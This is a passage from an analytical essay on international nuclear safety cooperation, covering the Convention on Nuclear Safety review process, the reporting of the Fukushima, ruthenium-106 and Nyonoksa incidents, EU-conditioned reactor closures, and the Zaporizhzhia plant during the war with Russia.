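The conference instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains three principles. New plants should meet an objective close to the Swiss one, which includes avoiding early radioactive releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Governments should regularly assess existing plants against the same objective and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" safety improvements in good time. National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account.

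The declaration is not legally binding, but it applied to all the parties at once, and they agreed to report on how they carried it out. For old plants, it leaves a government about as much room as Article 6 does, because the government still judges what is practicable. A European Union directive of July 2014 had already made a similar objective legally binding on member states, and courts can enforce it. At the 2026 meeting, the parties concluded that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the declaration's principles, but the governments had written those reports themselves.

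### A review, step by step

The parties normally review one another's reports every three years. Each cycle begins with national reports, in which governments explain article by article how they meet their duties and what they have done about points raised at earlier meetings. Reports for the 2026 meeting were due on 1 September 2025. The US report came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

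Any party then had until 15 December to send written questions to any other. The parties asked 5,481 questions, an average of more than 60 per report. Governments had to answer by 16 March 2026, and the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety counted 5,246 answers on time, 156 late answers and 79 unanswered questions. A country's plants probably get closer scrutiny at this stage than at the meeting itself, because specialists have three months to read a report and decide what is missing from it.

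The review meeting ran from 13 to 24 April 2026 in Vienna. In the first week the parties divided into seven country groups, each a mixture of states with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each government presented its report to its group and took further questions, and delegates from other groups could listen. The group then agreed on a country review report. Across all the countries, the groups recorded 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance, which others might copy. They also recorded 164 challenges, which are difficult tasks still ahead of a country, and 57 suggestions for improvement.

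Suppose a regulator is about to lose a third of its inspectors to retirement. The group might record this as a challenge, and the government would then have to say in its next report how many inspectors the regulator had since hired. If the regulator had hired none, the government would have to explain why to much the same people, but it would face no other penalty.

The country under review belongs to the group that assesses it, and each group works by consensus, so a government can resist wording it dislikes. The organisers introduced checklists to make the groups more consistent, but in 2026 the parties still noted that methods and results differed from one group to the next.

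In the second week all the parties met and adopted a summary report, also by consensus. Article 27 of the treaty keeps the debates confidential, so the public learns mainly what is in this report. It names the governments that failed to attend or to submit a report, but not those that received the 164 challenges. It also lists common problems, which in 2026 were staffing, extreme weather, supply chains, emergency planning during war and natural disasters, and the use of artificial intelligence in work related to nuclear safety.

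Outsiders can find out more if a government lets them. When the meeting opened, twelve parties had put their reports on the IAEA's public website. The rest were to appear there 90 days after the meeting, unless their governments objected. Some regulators also publish the review's conclusions about their own country, though they tend to choose the favourable parts. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a notice from the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, reports praise for the country's inspections and emergency preparations, and the parties' agreement that Lithuania was properly meeting its obligations.

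### Who takes part

Membership has grown much faster than the number of countries with reactors. According to NTI, 50 of 55 parties attended the review meeting in 2005, and 77 of 80 did in 2017. The pandemic delayed the next meeting, and 81 of 91 parties attended a joint eighth and ninth meeting in March 2023, according to the yearbook article *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. In April 2026, 87 of 98 attended, the most so far but a smaller share than in 2017.

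Fewer governments take a full part than attend. In 2026 thirteen parties submitted no report and eleven sent theirs late. Eight came to Vienna but gave no presentation on their own country, and 33 had asked no written questions. The officers complained of the same problem in 2017 and 2023. Most of the absentees matter little to reactor safety, since none of the eleven parties that stayed away and none of the thirteen without a report has a nuclear power plant. But China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, reported late, and Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three countries that answered none of the questions they received.

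One party also reported at the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its duties because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict, a reference to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant. Other parties recorded their disagreement.

The convention does not bind governments that have not joined it. In June 2013, NTI reports, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia pressed Iran to join. Iran's Bushehr plant is in an earthquake zone and closer to five Arab Gulf capitals than to Tehran. Iran was then the only country operating a nuclear power plant outside the convention, and it is not on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of the 98 parties. Iran's operators have let WANO review Bushehr, but the Iranian government has not accepted a duty to answer its neighbours' questions about the plant.

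## Did the cooperation make reactors safer?

There are three separate questions: whether governments reported their accidents, whether their plants became safer, and whether international cooperation caused any improvement. A government can report an accident promptly while its plants stay dangerous, and plants can improve for reasons unrelated to treaties or visiting engineers.

### What governments reported

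An earthquake struck Japan at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, and the tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant about fifty minutes later. By 8:45 that evening, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011), Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had told the IAEA's emergency centre in Vienna that the plant was on heightened alert and that nobody had detected a release. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the building around Unit 1 the next afternoon, and the IAEA posted NISA's report about six hours later. These are the IAEA's publication times, so NISA's messages may have arrived earlier. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet government stayed silent for nearly 68 hours.

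Japan's openness is weaker evidence for the convention than it looks, because a television camera filmed the explosion and no government could have hidden it. Other parts of the system worked less well. In a presentation, the IAEA (2016) noted that Japan never invoked the Assistance Convention and that nobody used the IAEA's network of registered rescue teams. Countries sent help directly to Japan instead. Governments also gave their citizens in Japan conflicting advice. The United States told Americans to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. The IAEA's emergency centre ran round the clock for 54 days with 230 staff, but the IAEA could not make governments agree on what was safe.

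The 2017 release was a harder test because its source was not obvious. On 2 October an Italian laboratory reported ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year, in the air over Milan. It alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network that laboratories in five countries set up in the mid-1980s and that now links 22 countries. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories found the same isotope that day. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) gathered more than 1,100 air measurements. Even the highest, 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre at Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September, was harmless. But the paper estimates the total release at about 250 terabecquerels (250 trillion decays per second), nearly 500 times the ruthenium that escaped in the 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, the Russian military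 complex.

Masson and colleagues found the likely source mainly by ruling out others. A reactor accident would have released many fission products, but the filters held almost nothing except ruthenium. This pointed to a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. The measurements did not fit Russian officials' suggestion that a satellite had burned up with a ruthenium battery on board. A satellite would have left the most ruthenium at high altitude, but an Austrian mountain station at 3,105 metres measured far less than Klagenfurt, in the valley. A Romanian source was unlikely because the cloud was already hundreds of kilometres wide when it reached Romania. The researchers traced the wind backwards and found that the air that reached Zimnicea had passed close to Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the southern Urals, on 25 or 26 September.

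The evidence from the ground was weaker. A French group that sampled soil about 16 kilometres from Mayak found raised ruthenium in only one of eight places, and Masson and colleagues accepted that this was inconclusive. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) compared the stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna with those in various kinds of spent fuel. The isotopes matched fuel from a VVER, the Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactor, at the end of its normal life. Fuel irradiated briefly to make weapons plutonium would have left a different mixture. Masson's and Hopp's groups both thought the leak might have happened while Mayak was processing unusually fresh spent fuel to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

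Russia denied it throughout. On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 states for measurements and information about any known source. All of them sent data, and none reported an accident. Two days later the regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a release. On 21 November Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, said it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak then denied being the source. A commission of Russian and foreign experts, convened by an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had been released. It ended its second meeting in April 2018 without naming a source.

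Hopp and colleagues think the ruthenium release was probably the largest accidental one ever from civil reprocessing. Even if it came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the Early Notification Convention by not reporting it, because the release did no harm abroad.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Scientists from the Russian nuclear agency said radiation in Severodvinsk, about 40 kilometres away, had briefly reached twice the normal level. Two days later Roshydromet put it at 16 times normal, the environmental group Bellona reported. On 26 August Roshydromet said the cloud had contained isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum. Fission produces these elements, so they suggest a reactor more than a simple radioactive battery.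 In October the United States told a United Nations committee that the blast came from a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The missile had been on the seabed since a failed test in early 2018, according to *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019).

When the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia replied that the convention did not apply, because the site "does not belong to the facilities for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports this reply and a second cause for suspicion, which was that some of Russia's seven radionuclide stations in the worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data two days after the explosion. By 13 August only two were still transmitting. Russian officials blamed communication problems and pointed out that sending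 the data was voluntary. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher quoted by DW, noted that the stations that stopped transmitting were the ones most likely to detect the plume.

Russia's stated reason was weak, because the convention also covers military reactors and the missile appears to have carried one. Russia had a stronger argument, that the release was too small to affect another country, which seems to be true. The Soviet promise of 1986 to report weapons accidents voluntarily would not have applied either, since it also concerned effects abroad.

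In both cases outsiders worked out roughly what had happened, as the Swedes had in 1986. The detector networks that governments strengthened after Chernobyl made this possible for the ruthenium. But neither the IAEA nor other governments could compel Russia to explain itself, and in the Nyonoksa case some of the instruments were in Russia, which could switch them off.

### What the shutdown figures show

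Nuclear plants certainly run more smoothly than they used to. In 2010 the head of INPO, the American operators' institute, told the Oil Spill Commission that in the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 per cent of its possible output and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91 per cent and had no automatic shutdowns, and its workers received about a sixth of the earlier radiation dose. The World Nuclear Association, which reports this testimony, adds that an index combining several of these indicators rose from 76 per cent in 1998 to 92 per cent in 2003 and then levelled off. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer outside the United States, and the worldwide rate fell by more than half during the 1990s.

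Automatic shutdowns matter for safety because each one puts the reactor through a sudden change and relies on the emergency systems to work. The Three Mile Island accident began with one. A plant that shuts down automatically seven times a year probably also has worn equipment, badly trained staff or both.

It is much harder to say why the numbers improved. INPO started work in 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years and made utilities train their crews on better simulators. Owners also had a financial motive, since replacement power for a large idle reactor can cost around a million dollars a day. Several of the least economic American plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the national average without any improvement at the remaining plants. And INPO's figures cover a single country with a strict regulator, so they are weak evidence of what WANO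 achieved in the other thirty.

A fair test would compare reviewed plants with similar unreviewed ones. This was briefly possible in the 1990s, when WANO had reviewed only some of its members, but researchers would have needed WANO's confidential reports. Since 2009 there has been no unreviewed group. Rees's study, the strongest case that peer pressure worked, relies on interviews with people in the industry, who are good witnesses to what changed in the plants but less reliable on why.

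The indicators also don't measure the risk of another accident like Chernobyl. Japanese reactors had some of the world's lowest rates of unplanned shutdown before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but those rates didn't show whether the plant's sea wall was high enough.

Counting the disasters themselves is not much more help. By the time of Chernobyl, the world's power reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had melted a large part of a core. In the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since then there has been one such accident, at Fukushima, although it destroyed three reactors. At the old rate there would have been about eight, but three accidents in total are very few to reason from. Even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least two of the three would fall in the first fifth of the operating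 time. Counting melted reactors instead of accidents gives two up to and including Chernobyl and three since. Reactors have probably become safer, but the accident record is too short to prove it, let alone to show which institution deserves the credit.

### Money, and the price of joining the EU

Reactors in Eastern Europe offer better evidence about what made reactors safer, because governments there faced different pressures at different times. Moscow paid for the most urgent repairs itself, before any Western money arrived. Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, as they had announced in Vienna in 1986, and cut the time for a full emergency shutdown from 18 seconds to about 12.

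In the summer of 1991 an IAEA team found the four older units at Kozloduy in Bulgaria in such bad condition that it thought it imprudent to keep running them. Bulgaria took the two oldest out of service for repairs, and the European Community paid for WANO to help. Without that money, Bulgaria could hardly have fixed the faults the team had found.

At their Munich summit in July 1992, G7 leaders agreed on a wider programme for Soviet-designed reactors, covering daily operation, quick technical repairs and stronger regulators. The following year donors set up the Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which gave grants for equipment the plants could not afford. Engineers from eight Western countries joined colleagues from Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania in an IAEA review of the RBMK that began in 1994. The IAEA ran similar projects for the other Soviet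 designs until about 2000. In 1997, according to the World Nuclear Association, a maintenance training centre opened at Hungary's Paks plant, where crews from several countries could practise repairs on real reactor parts. Hungary shared the cost with the IAEA, Japan, the United States and several European governments.

The donors wanted some reactors closed, such as the RBMKs and the oldest VVERs, but safer equipment would make it easier to keep those reactors running. So the donors attached conditions to the grants. The table compares the promises that governments made in the 1990s with what they did.

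| Reactors | Promise made in the 1990s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria | Close by 1997 | Closed at the end of 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4, Bulgaria | Close by the end of 1998 | Closed at the end of 2006 |
| Bohunice V1 (two units), Slovakia | Close by 2000 | Closed at the end of 2006 and 2008 |
| Ignalina (two units), Lithuania | Run only until the fuel channels wore out | Closed at the end of 2004 and 2009 |
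| Chernobyl 3, Ukraine | Close by 2000 | Closed in December 2000 |
| Metsamor 2, Armenia | Close by 2004 | Still running in 2025 |

Bulgaria had accepted a grant of 24 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for Kozloduy in 1993. The closures depended on having other sources of electricity, and the dates passed with all four reactors still running. When Bulgaria wanted to start membership talks with the European Union in 1999, the EU made early closure a condition. Units 3 and 4 shut down on 31 December 2006, hours before Bulgaria joined. Lithuania closed Ignalina on the same terms, although the plant supplied more than two thirds of its electricity. The EU committed about 3.8 billion euros for the years 1999 to 2020 to help Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia dismantle their plants and replace the power.

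Making reactor closures a condition of EU membership worked on governments that had let earlier closure dates slip, but the condition took no account of safety upgrades. Kozloduy 3 and 4 in Bulgaria had been through years of upgrades, and in 2002 an IAEA mission judged them comparable to improved plants of the same age elsewhere. Bulgaria closed them anyway because membership depended on it.

Money had mixed results in countries that were not offered EU membership. In 1995 Ukraine promised the G7 that it would close Chernobyl in return for financial help, and it shut the last reactor there on the promised date. Armenia turned down an EU offer of 100 million euros to close the Metsamor plant, which produces a large part of the country's electricity and stands in an earthquake zone. Russia did not want to join the EU and could pay for much of the work itself. It upgraded its RBMKs, extended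 their licences, and was still running seven of them in 2025.

Peer pressure and money worked together. Outside experts told donors which plants were worst and what to buy for them, and East European managers who had visited Western stations knew what the equipment was for. But the biggest single reduction in risk in the region probably came from closing reactors. The EU secured most of those closures by making them a condition of membership, which neither WANO nor the Convention on Nuclear Safety could do.

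### Fukushima as a test

Japan's nuclear operators could afford safety improvements and had belonged to WANO from the start, and the government had joined every relevant treaty. If exchanging knowledge were enough to prevent accidents, cooperation should have worked in Japan.

In June 2007 ten senior regulators from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste of France, spent six days in Tokyo at the Japanese government's invitation. They compared Japan's regulatory system with the IAEA's standards, an exercise they described as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) called the legal framework comprehensive. It asked the government to clarify the division of roles between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body that also wrote safety guides, and asked NISA to keep its relations with industry frank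 but formal. None of its five priority recommendations was to take NISA out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

They had noticed the right area, since most accounts of why Japan was unprepared include both confused responsibilities and a close relationship with industry. But the advice was mild, and NISA was free to act on it at its own pace.

The reviewers also praised Japan for investigating major operating events thoroughly and making its operators correct the causes. The IAEA director general's 2015 report on the accident reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that Japan's rules had not taken adequate account of operating experience at home or abroad, including cases in which floods had disabled safety equipment. No rule required operators to reassess natural hazards during a plant's life, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety already bound Japan to regular safety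 assessments.

Japan already had the information that mattered. In 2002 a government earthquake research body published a new model of where large earthquakes might occur off the coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used it in a trial calculation that produced a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, close to the height of the 2011 flood. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the official estimate of tsunami height at the time was under 6 metres. TEPCO commissioned further studies but did not strengthen the plant's defences in the meantime. According to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA's director general blamed a widespread belief that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. Operators held this belief, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged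 it.

WANO's reviews did not yet cover a plant's design or site, so a review team would have had no reason to measure the sea wall. The fault lies more with the system than with the reviewers. No outside body that looked at Fukushima Daiichi was responsible for checking whether the wall was high enough, and TEPCO had no duty to show any of them its tsunami calculation. The 2007 team, which was there to review regulation, could have asked why Japan had no rule on reassessing hazards.

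Japan did learn from some warnings. Sixteen days after the regulators left Tokyo, an earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant they had visited, harder than its designers had allowed for. TEPCO then built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi, which opened in July 2010. Eight months later the staff managed the accident from there, and they probably could not have stayed on the site without it.

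Something similar happened at Tokai Daini, a plant further down the coast owned by another company. In 2007 the local prefecture published a new tsunami forecast, and the company began raising the wall around its seawater pumps. The work was not quite finished when the tsunami arrived, and flooding disabled one of the three emergency diesel generators. The other two kept running, and the operators cooled the reactor down safely.

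## How complete was the separation from weapons and war?

The claim that governments "desecuritized" reactor safety after 1986 means that they stopped treating it in the secretive, emergency manner they kept for weapons. This could be wrong if they had never treated civil reactors that way, or if they never fully stopped. The Soviet officials who kept quiet about Chernobyl's control rods worked in an industry that had grown out of the bomb programme. But the tsunami calculation that TEPCO left in its files before the Fukushima accident was not a military secret.

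### Talks that continued through the arms disputes

The best evidence that nuclear safety was kept separate from weapons and war is that the accident conventions went ahead while the superpowers clashed over other issues. On 27 May 1986, six days after the IAEA's Board called for the conventions, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer keep to SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting missiles and bombers. At the end of August the KGB arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff as a spy, and in September the United States ordered 25 members of the Soviet mission to the United Nations to leave. Delegates in Vienna adopted both conventions on 26 September, before Daniloff had been allowed to go home. Two weeks later Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on nuclear arms at Reykjavik. The notification convention still came into force before the end of October.

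Different people worked on arms control and nuclear safety. Arms negotiators met in Geneva, while lawyers and nuclear specialists drafted the accident treaties in Vienna. The treaties' binding duties did not cover warheads. On 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on "civilian" reactor safety, and their regulators and engineers set up joint working groups under it.

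For a time, the practice of giving warning even extended to military accidents. On 3 October 1986, an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 off Bermuda. It was carrying two reactors and more than a dozen nuclear missiles. Moscow told Washington the next day and announced the accident through its news agency, neither of which it would probably have done before Chernobyl.

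### The military ancestry of the Chernobyl reactor

The RBMK descended from reactors that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. In the first of these, which started up at Mayak in 1948, water cooled uranium in tubes that ran through a stack of graphite. The chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, used a similar arrangement for the small power station that opened at Obninsk in 1954, and his institute later scaled it up into the RBMK. The combination of graphite and cooling water allowed the positive void coefficient that made Chernobyl unstable at low power. The pressurised-water reactor, now the most common type, also has military origins, in the American submarine programme, but does not share this instability.

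The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the American reactor most similar to the RBMK, and in 1986 it was still producing plutonium for the military as well as electricity. It was moderated by graphite and cooled by water, and it had no full containment. The Department of Energy owned it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over it. After Chernobyl the department ordered reviews, shut the reactor for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it, partly because the country already had enough plutonium.

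Military organisation also affected what Soviet operators knew. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made Soviet nuclear weapons, owned the Leningrad power station, where a fuel channel burst in November 1975. Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry, and its staff never learned what caused the burst. When a channel burst in Chernobyl's Unit 1 in September 1982, the KGB kept its reports on the leak secret. But secrecy was only part of the problem, since the designer had told the plants about the control-rod fault and left it uncorrected. Such neglect also happens where there are no state secrets, as at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

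The Soviet Union continued to keep secrets at home after the accident, even as it became more open abroad. In June 1986, two months before Soviet scientists impressed their audience in Vienna, a directorate of the Soviet health ministry ordered staff to classify data on the accident and on the doses that clean-up workers had received. Detailed maps of the contamination did not appear in Soviet newspapers until early 1989.

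Western governments behaved in much the same way when the reactor was a military one. In October 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would damage his attempt to persuade the United States to share weapons secrets with Britain again. The government released it in 1988. A waste tank had exploded at Mayak less than two weeks before the fire. The CIA learned of it within a few years and did not tell the public either.

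The technical delegates of 1986 also had closer ties to the weapons programmes than their job titles suggest. Valery Legasov was first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, which the Soviet government had set up to build its bomb. John Herrington, who spoke for the United States at the special session, ran the department that made American warheads. The first president of INPO, the American operators' institute, was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of the first nuclear submarine. Two months after WANO was founded in Moscow, the Soviet government merged its civil atomic energy ministry into the weapons ministry. The merged ministry's successor, the state corporation Rosatom, still runs Russia's power reactors and makes its warheads.

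Governments separated civil nuclear safety from weapons work as a subject far more than they separated the institutions or people involved. The same ministry could discuss a civil plant's cooling pumps with foreigners and refuse to discuss the ministry's plutonium reactors, because officials largely agreed on which installations counted as civil.

### Sabotage and safety after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made it harder to separate safety from security. A hijacked airliner could cause the kind of damage to a reactor that engineers had previously expected only from an accident. In March 2002 the IAEA's Board approved a programme against nuclear terrorism, funded by voluntary contributions, and the Agency came to run it from the same department as its safety work. In 2005 the parties to the treaty on physical protection of nuclear material agreed to extend it to the sabotage of civil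 installations. The Agency's Safety Fundamentals of 2006 call for designing safety and security measures together, so that neither weakens the other. For example, a locked steel door that slows down an intruder can also delay an operator who has to reach a valve during a fire.

Planning for accidents and attacks together made sense, but it also brought secrecy. In February 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for an attack that destroyed a large part of the site, including by finding ways to cool the fuel with portable equipment. It kept the details confidential because they could have helped an attacker. It briefed NISA, the Japanese regulator, but NISA did not pass the measures on to the power companies. The commission that Japan's parliament set up after Fukushima concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed them on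 and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had put them in place.

The pumps and hoses that the American order called for would have worked equally well after a tsunami, but knowledge of them spread poorly because engineers had classed it as protection against terrorists. By 2002, then, governments were moving toward treating at least some safety knowledge as a security matter.

### Zaporizhzhia, a power station on the front line

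On 4 March 2022, in the second week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia plant after a fight that set a training building on fire. The plant is the largest nuclear power station in Europe, with six reactors and 5.7 gigawatts of capacity. Neither the 1986 treaties nor the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) has rules for a plant that one party has taken from another by force. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations but allows exceptions.

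Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, improvised. Two days before the capture he had listed seven conditions for keeping nuclear sites safe in wartime, which the Agency calls the seven indispensable pillars:

- physically intact buildings
- working safety and security systems
- staff who can make decisions free of undue pressure
- power from the grid
- supplies and transport
- radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements
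- reliable communication with the regulator

The *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), issued by a group of governments and published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the list as derived from both the Agency's safety standards and its nuclear security guidance. In May 2023 Grossi gave the United Nations Security Council five further principles for Zaporizhzhia itself, including that nobody should fire at or from the plant or keep heavy weapons there.

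Grossi led the first IAEA team across the front line to Zaporizhzhia in September 2022. Some of its members stayed, and the Agency has kept staff there ever since. According to the IAEA's *Update 258* (2024), the 25th team had arrived by then, and the Agency also had staff at Ukraine's other nuclear sites. The staff at Zaporizhzhia can observe and report, but cannot give orders. In a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, Russia's foreign ministry maintained that they were there with Russia's consent and "strictly as long as our country considers their stay there justified".

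The Zaporizhzhia plant has generated no electricity since September 2022, and all six reactors are in cold shutdown. The iodine-131 in its fuel, the isotope that did so much harm after Chernobyl, has decayed away. The fuel also gives off much less heat than it did in 2022, so an accident would probably develop slowly. But the fuel still contains plenty of caesium and needs electric pumps to keep it cool.

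The power supply got much worse in 2026. The plant had ten external lines before the war. It lost all outside power for the twelfth time since the invasion on 13 December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. By 25 November 2026 the total had reached 28. One outage, in August and September, lasted 18 days and ended when Grossi arranged a local ceasefire so that crews could clear mines and repair the line (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026).

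An eighth ceasefire followed in October, but fighting destroyed the repaired equipment again within weeks. The Insider (2026), an independent Russian news site, reported that the IAEA knew of no new diesel deliveries to the plant since March. When the last line failed on 25 November, four generators started, and the staff soon switched off two of them and the heating to save fuel. They also stopped the pumps that cool the reactors and planned to run them only from time to time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The IAEA thought the diesel would last more than ten days. On 1 December Rosatom's head proposed a ninth ceasefire from 5 December, but Ukraine had not yet replied, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026).

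Enemies have held brief local ceasefires so that electricians could repair a power line that the fighting kept cutting. No treaty required them to. This is the clearest case of safety cooperation between states at war.

Grossi keeps both sides talking partly by refusing to say who fires at the plant. In November, Javan Online (2026), an Iranian news site, quoted him as saying that the IAEA's staff were observers, not political analysts, and could comment only on what they had verified independently. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges IAEA leadership not to side with Russia*, Yurii Vitrenko, Ukraine's envoy in Vienna, accuses the Agency's leaders of hiding behind "technocratic rhetoric" and so helping Russia escape responsibility. Grossi could hardly arrange ceasefires while accusing one side, but his neutrality does treat Russia, which seized the plant, the same as Ukraine.

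Russia also uses ordinary safety procedures to strengthen its claim to own the plant. Its nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor, has licensed three of the six reactors, the latest in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua (2026). In November it began considering a licence for a fourth, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). That month Grossi proposed Alexey Ferapontov, the regulator's deputy head, as one of his deputy directors general. Ukraine's foreign minister called the plan "categorically unacceptable", according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint Russian official to senior post* (2026).

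### The war inside the CNS and WANO

Russia and Ukraine both attended the CNS review meetings of 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the parties adopted their summary report unanimously, which the Czech regulator SÚJB, whose head chaired the meeting, called a great success in *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023). But unanimity required a text that described "the extraordinary circumstances in Ukraine" without naming Russia's part in them. Afterwards 41 parties protested in a statement published by the EEAS that every country group had discussed the invasion's effects on safety and that the report did not reflect this accurately.

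The dispute was sharper in 2026, because Russia reported on Zaporizhzhia as its own plant. Euratom and 26 EU members rejected the claim in a written statement, which eleven other states supported. The United States and Hungary, which had both signed the 2023 protest, did not join. The statement listed ten articles of the convention, on matters from staffing to emergency plans, that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government separately argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant under Article 4, and asked the meeting to reject the Russian report.

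The meeting's president asked for a "non-political environment", and Grossi urged delegates to take geopolitical issues elsewhere. The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety then adopted a summary that dealt with the dispute in a footnote. The text no longer names Ukraine except in the list of participants. The review process still worked, in the sense that engineers continued to question one another. A Russian official was one of three speakers in a special session on strengthening national regulators, and Ukraine submitted 276 written questions, about one in twenty of the total. But the parties could not agree whose report to read on the reactors where war was most likely to cause an accident.

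The convention gives its duties to states, so a government that reports on a plant's safety also claims the territory the plant stands on. The parties therefore could not discuss Zaporizhzhia as a purely technical matter, even if they all wanted to.

WANO, which deals with companies instead of territory, adjusted more easily. Its Moscow centre had been responsible for Ukraine's plants since 1989. On 31 March 2022 WANO's board moved the Ukrainian operator Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The invasion does not fully explain the move, because the chairmen of both centres had already signed an agreement for Paris to take over the company's peer reviews, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* (2019) reports. The closed Chernobyl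 plant left because of the war. In Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, its management complained that the Moscow centre had not condemned Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, but said the plant would remain a member of WANO and keep taking part in exchanges. So WANO kept both countries' operators as members by letting them stop dealing with each other directly.

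The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which works on similar technical questions, suspended Russia in April 2022 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*). The IAEA kept Russia in, although Ukraine wanted Russia's seat on the Board suspended and the Statute amended to restrict an aggressor's rights (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine calls for Russia's removal from IAEA*, 2026). Working on a technical subject did not protect Russia's place in a mostly Western organization, but Russia stayed in the bodies that were meant to include every country and whose rules make it hard to remove a member.

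### Does "desecuritized" fit?

Safety cooperation may have survived because officials kept weapons out of it. The events of 1986 support this, as does the way presidents of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) meetings avoided the word "aggression" in their summaries. If delegates had insisted on settling the arms race first, or on naming the aggressor in 2023, they would probably have had no agreed text. But this approach also left out the hardest cases. The CNS never covered military reactors, and when a civil plant became a military position, the parties could only note that they disagreed.

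The other reading is that governments never strongly treated reactor safety as a security matter, so they had little to undo. This is largely right for Western power stations, as the public inquiry into Three Mile Island shows. It fits the Soviet Union much less well, since the KGB kept its reports on a burst fuel channel secret.

The label "desecuritization" therefore fits one change well, the Soviet government's treatment of accidents at its civil power stations between 1986 and about 1989. Even then, it fits what happened at home better than what happened abroad. Abroad, Soviet officials began to talk to other engineers, usually in private, which is closer to what Hansen calls depoliticising the subject. At home, by 1989, citizens could read contamination maps and protest against new reactors, which is much nearer to her meaning of desecuritization. Gorbachev's wider policy of openness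 contributed more to this domestic change than the conventions did, since neither convention gave Soviet citizens a right to information.

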